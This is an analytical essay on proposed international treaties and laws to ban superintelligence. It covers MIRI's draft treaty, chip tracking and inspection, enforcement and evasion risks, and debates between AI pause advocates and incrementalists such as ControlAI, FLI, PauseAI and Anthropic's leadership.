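### What changed from earlier drafts

Before MIRI's treaty, Miotti (2023) proposed the same limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, while he was at Conjecture. His draft was stricter in some ways. It would have regulated systems from 10²¹ FLOP upwards and banned human-level AI as well as superintelligence. It would also have banned possessing or using any system above the cap, including GPT-4, whereas MIRI's treaty lets people keep the models they already have.

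In other ways, Miotti's draft was much weaker. It defined algorithmic improvements but did not restrict research on them, and relied on yearly meetings to lower the cap as methods improved. The cap counted operations in 32-bit arithmetic, so a developer that trained in a faster 16-bit format could have argued that few of its operations counted. States would have had to report large concentrations of advanced chips, but the draft did not specify how large. It also left enforcement to an international agency that member states would negotiate later.

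Miotti's position has also changed. His 2023 draft would have let the agency lift the cap once it had compelling evidence that it could build superintelligence safely. The prohibition ControlAI now seeks does not include that provision.

*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanied MIRI's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025, has the same limits on training and chips as the November version. The limit of 16 H100s is twice what the book suggests, though the draft describes it as probably still safe for some time. The two versions differ mainly in who makes decisions. The September draft would create an International Superintelligence Agency that every member state helps to govern, with a council of 15. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would each have a seat, other countries would elect the remaining ten, and a majority could change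 the limits.

Two months later, MIRI's researchers proposed giving all of this power to the United States and China. They argue that these two countries matter most to any agreement on AI, and that a small council can act faster. Fewer governments would also have to trust one another with secrets. But Britain, France and Russia would lose their guaranteed votes. Some British campaigners want their country to lead the way to a treaty, but under this proposal Britain could have no formal say in running it.

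The November version is also stricter for developers. The September draft let a developer go ahead with a medium-sized run if it had reported the run and heard nothing for 30 days, while the November version requires approval from both countries' inspectors. But its research rules are narrower, at least on paper. The September draft restricted any work that made the methods behind frontier models more capable or efficient, and all research on kinds of AI other than machine learning. The November version restricts such work only if it would bring superintelligence materially closer or make the treaty harder to verify.

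### How four texts draw the line

The last column gives the likely result under each text's definition if a company wanted to train an ordinary language model with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about as much as gpt-oss-120B took.

| Text | What counts as superintelligence | What officials could check earlier | Could the company train its model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLI's statement | AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks | Not specified | Probably, but the text sets no limit |
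| British bill | AI that can defeat or get around the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police | Dangerous skills such as hacking, and automated AI research | Depends on what the model learns and what precautions the company takes |
| American bill | AI that exceeds humans in most domains, or could destroy or disempower humanity | Abilities such as deception, and 10²⁵ operations during the pause | Yes under the pause, perhaps not under the ban on precursors |
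| MIRI's treaty | AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity | 10²⁴ FLOP of training, 16 H100s, and restricted research | No |

MIRI's treaty gives the clearest answer, and the company would know it before spending any money. But the answer has little to do with this particular model, which might be harmless. The British bill's test is closer to whether the model is dangerous, so the company might not know the answer until it had trained the model. FLI's definition is probably the closest to what most people mean by superintelligence, but it wouldn't help an official decide about this company.

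### Can a law define something that does not exist?

Critics can object to all four texts that a law can't be precise about a technology nobody has built. A court would have no example to compare a new system with, and experts disagree about which abilities would come first. This is a fair criticism of the definitions in the second column.

MIRI replies that a law can define the steps that lead to superintelligence. Under Article II, anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is assumed to be trying to build it, so officials would only have to prove how large the training run was. The similar presumption in the British draft depends on an expert's judgement instead.

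States have made such rules before. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test nuclear weapons of more than 150 kilotons underground, partly to slow the development of larger warheads. A later international agreement banned laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. Scher and colleagues cite both agreements, and they use the first to show that numerical limits prevent arguments about what a treaty means.

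However, the size of a training run is only a rough guide to what a model can do, whereas a bomb's yield directly measures how destructive it is. Scher and colleagues would rather limit training by what the resulting system can do, but nobody can reliably predict that beforehand. Their limit on training size will therefore ban some harmless models, and it might permit a dangerous one if someone found a much better way to train it.

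The research restrictions are meant to prevent that second mistake, but they bring back the original problem. For example, a hospital's researchers might find a way to train X-ray-reading systems with a tenth of the usual computation, and their method might also work for language models. Medical research is exempt, but methods that greatly reduce the cost of training general-purpose AI are not. Officials would have to decide how much closer the discovery brought the world to superintelligence, which they could not measure. The September draft would have been easier to apply here because it restricted anything that made frontier methods more efficient. MIRI narrowed the rule to spare harmless research, but this made the rule's boundary less clear.

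The reply works well for training runs and chips, but much less well for research. Even the limits on training help only if states adopt them early enough. The treaty allows people to keep running existing models because, in August 2025, those models did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. That may no longer be true, since companies now use AI to build their next models, as the AI Security Institute told Burnham. Scher and colleagues accept that once a model can automate a substantial part of AI research, states would also need to control how people use it, which would require more invasive monitoring. MIRI left the limits unchanged when it summarised the treaty in May 2026, but they may already need rewriting.

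## Could such a treaty be verified and enforced?

Limits on training and chips help only if countries keep to them. The United States and China, which would run MIRI's treaty, do not trust each other, so each would want evidence that the other was not secretly training a banned model. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide verification into three tasks: tracking every new AI chip, finding the chips that already exist, and checking that known chips are not being used for anything forbidden. They think that controlling AI hardware is promising and that known methods are good enough for new chips and monitored ones, but they expect the search for hidden chips to fail first.

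### Following new chips from the factory

Governments could start tracking new chips today because so few companies make them. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan produces about 90% of the most advanced processors, and three firms make nearly all the specialised memory that AI chips need. Inspectors would record each chip at the factory and follow it through packaging, sale and transport to a monitored data centre. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) describes this as more effective than hunting for undeclared data centres. Tracking chips this way requires no new technology, but it has not been tested internationally.

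Including Taiwan would be awkward because China claims the island. Scher and colleagues suggest copying an arrangement for nuclear power, under which Taiwan admits international inspectors without being a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. China is also building its own chip industry, and foreign inspectors would need access to those factories. Secret factories are a smaller worry for now, because factories for leading AI chips are too large and complex to build unnoticed.

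### Finding the chips that already exist

Satellites can already find large data centres, mainly by the equipment that removes their heat. Smaller ones look much more like ordinary buildings:

| Size, in Nvidia H100s | What an observer might notice from outside | Can satellites find it? |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Very large buildings, substations and power lines | Yes, and it is difficult to hide |
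| 10,000 | Rows of cooling towers beside an unusually small building | Usually, unless the owner disguises it |
| 1,000 | Air-cooled chillers like those on hotels and hospitals | Not reliably |
| 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | No |

The 10,000 figure comes from a single study, in which software detected every data centre above 10 megawatts in a set of satellite images but missed all four of the smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the treaty's registration limit of 16 H100s is about 600 times smaller than what can be reliably detected in satellite images.

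Scher and colleagues would close this gap with ordinary police powers. Each government would require owners to report their chips. It would also compare the reports with sales records, interview technicians, pay people to hand in chips and run sting operations against smugglers. These methods should work against a company or a criminal, but they are much weaker against a government hiding its own project, because that government controls the police and can alter the records.

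Many AI chips are already hard to trace. The research group Epoch AI has matched 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, but that around a million might remain unaccounted for. If 1% of that million were in one place and about as fast as H100s, they could finish a banned training run in little more than a day. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

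### Spies, informants and surprise inspections

Each country would rely mostly on its own intelligence agencies to find what satellites miss. These agencies have detected secret weapons programmes before, and intelligence from member states helped international inspectors uncover undeclared nuclear work in Iran and North Korea. AI projects are harder to detect because only their chips and data centres have much physical presence.

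The treaty would also protect whistleblowers and offer asylum to them and their families. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests strong incentives for informants, modeled on those of an American financial regulator that pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid over $2 billion since 2010. Rewards work against financial fraud, but they are untested for a secret military AI project, where an informant could face charges of treason.

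Under MIRI's proposal, if a tip looked credible, inspectors could demand entry to the suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country. But the United States and China would both have to approve each inspection, so either could block one on its own territory. The inspections would therefore be more useful against other countries than between the two that matter most. On paper, this is weaker than the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives countries no right to refuse a surprise inspection, though no member has ever requested one.

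### Checking what the chips are doing

Verification is much easier once inspectors know where the chips are. Inspectors could already stay on site, install cameras, and measure power use and network traffic. With 2025 methods, training a model requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished one does, so slow cables could prevent training while still allowing finished models to run. Inspectors could also repeat some of an operator's declared work and check that the results match.

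Monitoring built into the chips could eventually replace some inspectors, but it is still in development. A 2024 estimate put versions secure enough to resist a government two to five years away, and in late 2025 Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress since then. Software that reports a chip's location could be ready sooner, but owners could refuse to install it and governments could probably defeat it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) warns that owners might also have to modify or replace chips already in use.

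Scher (2025) acknowledged in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence* that telling harmless work from dangerous work is harder. A model that answers customers' programming questions and a model that designs a better AI are both trained models doing ordinary computation, so inspectors who looked only for training would miss the second. AI companies already scan users' requests for signs of weapons research, but it is unclear how much they catch.

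### What it would mean to cheat, or to refuse to join

A country accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The treaty's council could then order more monitoring, demand that the country give up chips, or call for sanctions. If someone still seemed to be building superintelligence, members could take "Protective Actions", which range from cyberattacks on the project to seizing its chips or bombing its data centre. Except in an emergency, they would first have to try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council.

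An attack would have to be proportionate, and the attacker would have to publish its reasons and the conditions for stopping. It could not use the attack to take territory or change a government. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

The council could not punish the United States or China, because each has a veto. But a member could attack without the council's approval if it had "credible evidence" that someone was trying to build superintelligence. The council would review the attack afterwards, but either country could again block a decision. Enforcement between the two superpowers would therefore depend on what each was willing to do alone.

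Members would enforce the treaty's limits even on a country that refused to join. They would not sell it AI chips or the equipment to make them, and would need permission to sell it many other advanced chips, including the kind used in phones. MIRI also proposes banning imports of its AI services and sabotaging forbidden research there. Researchers who moved there to do such work would risk arrest. If the country tried to build superintelligence, members could bomb its data centres.

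As an incentive to join, members could also use the coalition's computing clusters for approved purposes, and richer countries would help poorer ones pay for monitoring. A country with no plans to build advanced AI would probably gain by signing. A country that wanted to build its own would have to choose between accepting foreign inspectors and facing coercion from other countries, so its consent would mean little.

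### Is it more like a wartime alliance?

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) argues for treating the agreement as a defensive alliance and not just as arms control. Non-proliferation mostly denies a dangerous technology to reckless governments and terrorists, while letting the countries that already have it keep it. MIRI wants to stop everyone, including superpowers, from building superintelligence. It doubts that threats alone would deter people who expect superintelligence to bring them unlimited wealth and power, so it thinks the coalition would have to make building it impossible.

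Rivals have joined forces against a common danger before. Churchill, a committed anti-communist, allied with the Soviet Union, and China's Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to fight Japan. MIRI suggests the treaty could begin once one superpower was fairly sure that superintelligence would kill everyone and the other had enough doubt to hesitate. Such an alliance is more plausible than one that requires both governments to accept the whole argument of MIRI's book.

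The comparison is weaker on duration. The longest of the seven historical coalitions MIRI lists, between the Chinese Nationalists and Communists, lasted ten years, but MIRI's treaty might have to last for decades. Most of those allies were also fighting an enemy whose armies they could see. Under the treaty, the danger would come from a project that any member might secretly want to run itself. MIRI concedes that it is reasonable to object that the threat is not clear, external or possible to defeat, but expects the threat to become clearer with time.

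Under a proposal by eva b on the forum LessWrong, middle powers would form the first coalition without the superpowers and use trade restrictions to push other countries into a verification system such as MIRI's. They would have some leverage, because the Netherlands controls the key chipmaking machines and South Korea makes much of the memory. But to pressure the United States and China, they would have to risk their own trade with both.

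### Better algorithms would wear down the limits

The 16-chip limit assumes that AI training takes about as much computation as it does now. If training methods kept becoming three times as efficient each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, the limit would have to fall by two-thirds a year to give the same protection. Another sevenfold gain in efficiency, like the one from the transformer, would require an immediate sevenfold cut.

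The treaty would slow this down by banning the research. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, but calls the figure speculative. The table shows how many H100s would be as dangerous as 16 are today. Its last row uses the 10% estimate and assumes that progress slows in proportion to effort.

| How fast methods improve | After one year | After three years | When a single H100 matches 16 today |
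|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold a year | 5.3 | 0.6 | 2.5 years |
| Threefold a year, after an immediate jump as large as the transformer's | 0.7 | 0.1 | 9 months |
| Research effort falls to 10% | 14 | 12 | 25 years |

If research continued as usual, the chip limit would lose most of its value within three years. The council could keep lowering the limit, but inspectors already can't reliably find clusters far larger than 16 chips, and they would soon have to look for single chips. The treaty therefore depends on its research ban at least as much as on its chip controls.

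The 25-year figure is probably too optimistic. A few good researchers may make a disproportionate share of the discoveries, and AI may replace many of the other researchers. Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time a treaty takes effect. AI systems are easy to copy and harder to find than people.

### Training could be spread across small sites

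Someone could also avoid the limit by dividing a large cluster into many small ones. Suppose an organisation put 1,000 H100s in 63 ordinary buildings, with no more than 16 in each. No building would hold enough chips to need registration, and satellite images would show nothing unusual. If slow connections between the buildings reduced training to a tenth of its normal speed, the organisation would still finish a banned run in about four months.

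The treaty forbids spreading a cluster across several buildings, because chips that work together count as one cluster. It would also require countries to make reasonable efforts to monitor sales of loose chips. These rules don't make the scheme much easier to detect. Inspectors would still have to notice the purchases, trace the data passing between the buildings or hear from an informant. Koopmanschap and Barten expect training over slow connections to make hardware limits harder to maintain. Their analysis leaves out consumer chips, which would create even more places to search.

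### Research is hard to police without harming freedom

Researchers can make important discoveries with very little equipment. According to an analysis Scher cites, developers worked out about half of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with fewer than eight H100s. Scher calls experiments of this size "effectively undetectable", and the treaty lets anyone keep twice that many chips unregistered.

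Scher replies that many ideas work in small experiments but fail at larger scale, so researchers would eventually need more chips and be easier to notice. Fairly few people can advance frontier AI, probably tens of thousands. If the work became a crime, most of them would stop and investors would stop funding it. This argument is persuasive about companies, which need money, staff and customers, but less so about a handful of determined people or researchers whose government has secretly told them to continue.

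He lists 28 ways to check, and says some are not ready and others may prove undesirable. They include:

- auditors who work full-time inside AI companies
- AI that reads a company's code for signs of forbidden research
- monitoring software on researchers' work computers
- review of papers before publication
- lie detectors and sting operations

Some verification measures have precedents. American nuclear power plants have had resident inspectors since 1978, and the CIA requires its staff to take lie detector tests. But scientists have not established that lie detectors are reliable for screening, so a wrong result could put an innocent researcher under suspicion.

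Such a treaty would considerably restrict freedom of inquiry. It would ban some publication and teaching, and let officials question scientists and track where they worked. Scher and colleagues reply that uncontrolled development threatens freedom more, because it could leave between one and ten people in charge of the most powerful technology in history. This is a good argument if superintelligence is near and people could control it. Someone who thinks superintelligence is decades away would be accepting real restrictions now to prevent a distant danger.

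### A secret state project might win

Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a government could hide a data centre with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. Even 10,000 H100s could reach 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the treaty's limit, in about twelve days. A government that cheated would therefore not be limited to small models, but nobody knows whether that much compute would be anywhere near enough for superintelligence.

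Scher and colleagues answer that a secret project would need more than chips. It would have to hide many of its researchers and keep all of them quiet, and any who feared superintelligence would have a strong reason to talk. Its chips would also age, and it would struggle to replace them without the monitored factories. These are real obstacles, though ageing chips might not deter a government willing to run the project in short bursts.

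Destroying the world's AI chips could make cheating slower, since a country that wanted superintelligence might then need a decade or more to rebuild. The proposed treaty would keep the chips, on the grounds that people benefit from existing AI and that inspectors could verify its use. This makes the treaty easier to accept but gives members less time to react if someone breaks it.

The argument that superintelligence would kill the winner of the race too would deter only a government that believed it. A government with doubts, like the second superpower in MIRI's own scenario, might decide that losing to a rival was worse. Scher and colleagues admit that leaders might have to weigh the risk of someone else's secret project against the risk of abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence themselves. Suspicion could therefore end the treaty even if nobody was cheating.

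### Enforcement could cause a war

Scher and colleagues insist that force is a last resort. They wrote the power to attack into the treaty because they think clear rules deter cheating and make it harder for a country to misuse force. They also expect members could disable data centres without harming many people. As precedents, they mention Stuxnet, a computer virus that destroyed Iranian uranium centrifuges, and the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025.

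But Iran had no nuclear weapons. The treaty's hardest case would be an American strike on a data centre in China, or a Chinese strike on one in the United States, because the country attacked could respond with nuclear weapons. Neither government seems likely to keep a promise not to retaliate while its own territory is under attack. The evidence could also be poor, because a small secret data centre looks like an ordinary building. A false alarm might start a war, and the side that struck first might believe it was following the treaty.

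One of MIRI's alternatives looks less dangerous. American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's data centres, so that either country could permanently shut down the other's chips without bombing them. The draft does not include this option. Each government would have to accept that its rival could cripple its AI industry in a crisis, and the switches would not work against hidden data centres.

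### How far other weapons treaties are a guide

The comparison with nuclear arms control works best for chips. Nuclear weapons and advanced AI both depend on scarce inputs that few suppliers can make, and inspectors already use cameras and seals to monitor more than 700 civilian nuclear facilities. But unlike the amount of uranium needed for a bomb, the computing power needed to reach a given AI capability falls by two-thirds every year. The nuclear treaty has also survived failures. India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons without joining, and North Korea did so after leaving, despite heavy sanctions. By MIRI's reasoning, even one such failure with superintelligence could be fatal to humanity.

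The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that governments can restrict materials that ordinary industry also uses, and that inspectors can confirm the destruction of declared factories. It provides less evidence about secret factories, because no government has used its surprise inspections.

Biological weapons are the closest match for AI research, since a small laboratory can do dangerous work that looks much like legitimate science. The precedent is discouraging, because the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme for years after signing it. This shows that signing a treaty guarantees little when verification is weak. It doesn't prove that limits on AI research would fail, because MIRI's treaty would have inspectors.

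Governments have sometimes banned only what they could check. The 1963 test ban left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect. MIRI's draft, by contrast, bans some research that inspectors may never be able to find. Scher and colleagues accept that precedents show only that countries can adopt such measures, not that the measures would stop superintelligence.

They also acknowledge that "there is not yet political will to implement this agreement," though they think leaders would act if they understood the danger. Neither the United States nor China currently supports a halt. MIRI warns that the longer countries wait, the harder it will be to stop forbidden research, because methods and chips keep improving.

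## Does this work blur the line between pause advocates and incrementalists?

Pause advocates want to stop or suspend the development of more powerful general AI, while incrementalists normally pursue partial measures such as testing and audits. Neither the United States nor China wants to halt AI development, so the groups that do want a halt often ask governments for something smaller. ControlAI has asked British politicians for regulation and a kill switch, and MIRI's researchers are working on proposals for governments that would not sign its treaty.

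Pause advocates and incrementalists used to be easier to tell apart. AI safety groups mostly worked behind the scenes, in what Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* calls an "inside game", while people who wanted a halt signed open letters or protested. ControlAI works behind the scenes to get a ban.

### How the groups compare

The table compares the three main campaign groups with a protest group, PauseAI, and an incrementalist body, Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute does not campaign, but in the comments on his essay *The spectre haunting the AI safety community*, ControlAI's adviser Gabriel Alfour and a critic both count it among the bodies that prefer smaller steps.

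| | ControlAI | MIRI | FLI | PauseAI | AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final aim | A worldwide ban on superintelligence with no stated end | A worldwide halt until people understand AI far better | A ban until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it | A pause in AI development | Safer AI, while development continues |
| Immediate request | Regulation and a kill switch, then a bill to ban superintelligence | A treaty led by the United States and China | Signatures for a ban; advertisements for regulation | A pause; better safety testing by companies | Access to models; common safety standards |
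| Methods | Private briefings and draft laws | A book, interviews, a draft treaty and some marches | Open letters, polls and advertising | Lawful protest and some contact with politicians | Testing and advice to ministers |
| Candour about extinction risk | High in briefings, lower in its British statement | Very high | Names it last among several dangers | High | Warns about losing control, says less about extinction |
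| Ties to AI companies | Leaders came from the AI company Conjecture; Jaan Tallinn is a funder | Gifts from Tallinn | Tallinn is a co-founder | Campaigns against them | Relies on their voluntary cooperation |
| Partial measures | Accepts them as steps towards a ban | Advises against them but helps draft them | Accepts them | Asks for some | They are its whole approach |

The groups still differ clearly in their final aims, since ControlAI, MIRI and FLI want the law to forbid superintelligence and the institute does not. ControlAI's aim is narrower than a pause in one respect, because Miotti says its ban would leave other AI development alone. Its British bill might not achieve that, but "pause advocate" is still a slightly awkward label for ControlAI.

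A group's methods are a much worse guide to what it wants. ControlAI briefs politicians and drafts laws, as an incrementalist would. PauseAI has planned an American event called PauseCon, which a commenter on Alfour's essay took to be an attempt to speak directly to politicians or their staff. PauseAI has also made at least one request that any incrementalist could support. Its British campaign against Google accused Google DeepMind of breaking its promises about safety testing. Leicht's *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* mentions that campaign as a sign of PauseAI's growing popularity.

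Both camps also have ties to AI companies. All three groups that want a ban have links to Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, and the AI Security Institute depends on the goodwill of the developers it tests.

### Requests that an incrementalist could make

ControlAI's own requests are the best evidence that the line has blurred. Someone who wanted AI companies to carry on under stricter rules could sign its British campaign statement and support the kill-switch amendment, since neither would stop anyone from trying to build superintelligence. The amendment would have given ministers an emergency power and, as lgonza notes, required them to report on the possible causes of an AI emergency.

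On the web page that lists its supporters, ControlAI also invites MPs to champion "a surgical bill to regulate frontier AI systems". The bill it published in 2026 would ban superintelligence, with sentences of up to life in prison. A ban is a form of regulation, but an MP reading that description would probably expect a milder bill.

Alfour describes the strategy as "an incremental sequence of publicly verifiable political actions", each harder and more important than the last. ControlAI's political approach is therefore incremental, since it asks each politician for a little more at a time, but it does not pursue incremental policy because it does not think a series of small safety rules would add up to safety.

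Because of this overlap, some of ControlAI's supporters could reasonably feel they had got what they signed for if Parliament passed a law that only required testing and incident reports. The group would then have to persuade them again that the danger remained.

But similar methods are weak evidence of similar aims. Cancer charities and tobacco companies both brief legislators and comment on draft laws, though they want different things.

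### Aims that have not softened

ControlAI has asked for more over time, whereas an organisation drifting towards incrementalism would ask for less. In Britain it went from a statement about regulation to an amendment about shutdown powers, and then to a full ban. In the United States it gave congressional offices a draft ban within months of starting its briefings.

Miotti also rejects the most popular compromise, a slowdown, which he says would do nothing about the threat of extinction. That claim is too strong, because slower development would give researchers more time to learn how to control AI and governments more time to negotiate the ban Miotti wants. He may mean that a slower race still ends in superintelligence, which is true if nothing else changes. But ControlAI's own kill switch would not have stopped that race either, so the group is more willing to accept partial measures than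 its founder's words suggest.

MIRI is stricter. In a footnote to the draft treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, it advises governments against starting with smaller steps, such as keeping open the option of shutting down AI research later. It thinks the situation is "already clearly out-of-hand" and may not become much clearer before it is too late. MIRI adds that its technical governance team is still working on proposals for governments that prefer smaller steps, "in case they are helpful".

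This position is stricter than MIRI's in 2024, when its fallback was an "off switch" very similar to the smaller step that the footnote advises against.

MIRI's work on smaller steps is consistent with its advice. A doctor who recommends surgery may prescribe drugs to a patient who refuses it, without believing that the drugs are enough. Members of both chambers of Congress had asked MIRI which laws would help. On another page of the book's website, MIRI distinguishes laws that are easier to pass but serve mainly as "stepping stones" from laws that would "substantially address the core issues" but look harder to pass. MIRI wrote that it had "much more to say" about the second kind.

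FLI is the least consistent of the three, since it called for a ban and then, four months later, asked only for regulation in its advertisements. Its ban is also the closest to what some incrementalists want, at least as Stuart Russell reads it.

### Company leaders began asking for a slowdown

The two labels also changed meaning in 2026, because people who build AI began to ask for something once typical of pause advocates. Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, explained in June why many safety advocates, including his company, Anthropic, had asked for so little. Policymakers saw AI as an ordinary consumer technology, so advocates focused on transparency laws, chip export controls and data on how AI affects jobs. These measures would help governments understand what was coming and react quickly. He called them "not enough" but said they had "felt like all that was possible".

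Employees of leading AI companies then went further than their employers' earlier policies in an open letter about pacing. TheZvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, argues that companies and eventually governments must develop the ability to slow development before they need it. He also quotes a supportive statement from OpenAI, which believed that AI development might at some point accelerate so much that the world would have to slow it down.

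In September, Amodei called for a slowdown in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition encourages companies to take risks, but asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. He also pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race. A company in the lead can recommend caution more easily than one that is behind. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares and telling investors about a possible market of $30 trillion.

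Amodei answered part of this objection on 30 November by proposing laws that would bind everyone. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* lists the main proposals:

- risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally
- independent safety tests, with government power to block an unsafe model
- outside evaluators inside each company, with "employee-like access"
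- a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to help build its successor
- safety thresholds that a company must meet before it goes any further

The waiting period would fall far short of a halt. If a company needed six months to build each new model, a wait of 60 to 90 days would extend that to eight or nine months at most, and probably less because its staff could keep working during the wait.

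The power to block unsafe models could matter more. If the law required proof that a superintelligence was safe, and nobody could provide it, the result would be very similar to FLI's conditional ban. The effect would depend on how strict the thresholds were and who had the burden of proof.

Amodei does not want a ban. He wrote that stopping or pausing would be "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that it is possible to build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. MIRI would reverse the burden of proof and have everyone stop until there was good reason to think they could continue safely. Representative Greg Casar responded to the essay by promoting his own bill: "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control."

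Amodei's confidence comes from his view, set out in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), that the risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build and govern AI, so "how" to build it matters as well as "whether". TheZvi replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. TheZvi accepts that careful work solves most of the problems of today's systems. But Anthropic hopes other companies will copy its example, and TheZvi thinks this encourages them to race towards superintelligence while the safety practices they copy are still "woefully inadequate".

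Anthropic has slowed down a little on its own, delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. However, Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол*, an article in Bulgarian, reports that Anthropic had released two new frontier models earlier in November. It also reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI say they intend to slow this work, not stop it.

Wanting to slow AI development no longer distinguishes a pause advocate from an incrementalist, or even from the head of an AI company. They still differ in what they would do after the slowdown. Amodei would build more powerful AI once the tests were satisfactory, MIRI might wait for decades, and ControlAI has not said that it would ever allow superintelligence.

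### What the camps say about one another

ControlAI's leaders accuse many incrementalists of hiding what they believe. In a joint essay, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour describe a way of thinking they had met too often among safety researchers, investors and politicians. People who think this way believe a halt would be best but is impossible, so they ask only for what seems feasible. They avoid outright lies but keep quiet about their more extreme belief so that others will take the modest request seriously.

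In his later essay, Alfour extends the criticism to whole organisations. He says that government AI institutes, groups that test models and many policy bodies have deliberately avoided talking about extinction, and cites, among other examples, a trend report by the AI Security Institute that does not mention it. He thinks it is dishonest for people who work in AI policy and believe in the danger not to say so very clearly. He also thinks they misjudged their audience, since so many British politicians were willing to sign a statement that mentions extinction.

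Amodei's June essay partly supports Alfour's account, because in it Amodei admits that safety advocates chose their requests to suit the politics of the time. But he said so openly, and asking for less than you want is misleading only if you hide the rest. The same standard applies to ControlAI, which asks for less in its British statement than on its website.

A critic who replied under Alfour's essay thought his evidence was too weak for such a serious accusation. By the critic's count, 35 MPs had signed ControlAI's statement at the time, while 33 had signed an unrelated motion about the risks of chatbots. The critic then searched for public comments on AI by five of the signers and found only one, Ben Lake, who had mentioned superintelligence. The critic also argued that Alfour had not shown that briefings achieve more than better testing or more support for the AI Security Institute.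 This is a fair criticism of the numbers Alfour gave then. Sobel's bill and the letter to the prime minister, which came later, are stronger evidence.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected that ControlAI's earlier campaign against deepfakes was misleading, and suspected that the group cared less about deepfakes than about slowing AI down. If so, ControlAI had done what it now criticises. Alfour denied that the campaign was misleading, but he admits in his essay that ControlAI began with short campaigns on several subjects partly to attract funding, and he counts this as giving in to the same temptation.

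Incrementalists worry that demands for a ban will make the whole field lose credibility. tlevin, in *tlevin's shortform*, thinks AI safety groups rely too much on the idea that a radical proposal shifts what people consider reasonable. Such a proposal can also make its proposer and their allies look unreasonable. In tlevin's view, effective people in Washington tend to seek small victories that are useful in themselves, are hard to reverse, and bring current law closer to the law they ultimately want. tlevin admits knowing of little systematic evidence for either view.

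Others disagree with the ban itself. In a passage quoted in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the philosopher William MacAskill puts the risk of an AI takeover between 1% and 40%. He wants an "everything and the kitchen sink" approach, with many technical and political measures that each help a little. If the risk is at the lower end of his range, partial measures may be all that most governments would accept, but at 40%, MIRI could reasonably answer that such measures do far too little.

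Some of these complaints are older than ControlAI's campaign. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) interviewed people in the field. Their criticisms of the field included "advocating for an unhelpful pause", but also ignoring policy in the past and supporting the leading AI companies in ways that led to a race. The study chose interviewees partly for their range of opinion and could not get an interview with anyone at MIRI, so the list does not show how common each view was.

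Incrementalists also fear that officials will stop listening to anyone who talks about bans, but the evidence for this is mixed. ControlAI had no recorded meetings at the science department, but that might only be because it was new and had no contacts. MIRI found policymakers easier to talk to after its book came out.

Supporters of a mass movement criticise the professionals for a different reason. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that even the cleverest policy that today's politics would allow is like "a spiderweb trying to stop a Boeing 747". It urges campaigners to make a pause politically plausible first, even if they eventually choose another policy, and rejects any further "appeasement". PauseAI makes a similar claim in the title of its fundraising appeal, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI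 is building it*. A commenter on the appeal asked how PauseAI was telling volunteers that it had funds only until October. PauseAI's local chapters mostly run themselves, but its finances still contrast sharply with the $50 million a year that ControlAI hopes for.

These writers see professional lobbying as more insufficient than wrong, and ControlAI partly agrees, since it asks its subscribers to write to their representatives. Leicht, by contrast, advises against building a popular movement at all.

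Protest also brings a danger that private briefings do not. OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after a threat that police and the company attributed to an activist, reportedly a senior member of Stop AI. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that a man connected with a 2026 attack had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over about two years. PauseAI "unequivocally" condemned the attack. Opponents may blame a public group for what such people do, even though it cannot choose everyone who joins its chat server.

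### Does asking for a ban help or hurt narrower laws?

A demand for a ban could make mandatory testing look moderate, and companies might accept a modest law to avoid a harsher one. The demand could also make every safety law look like the start of a ban. Sociologists call the more extreme part of a movement its radical flank and have run experiments on how it affects support for moderates.

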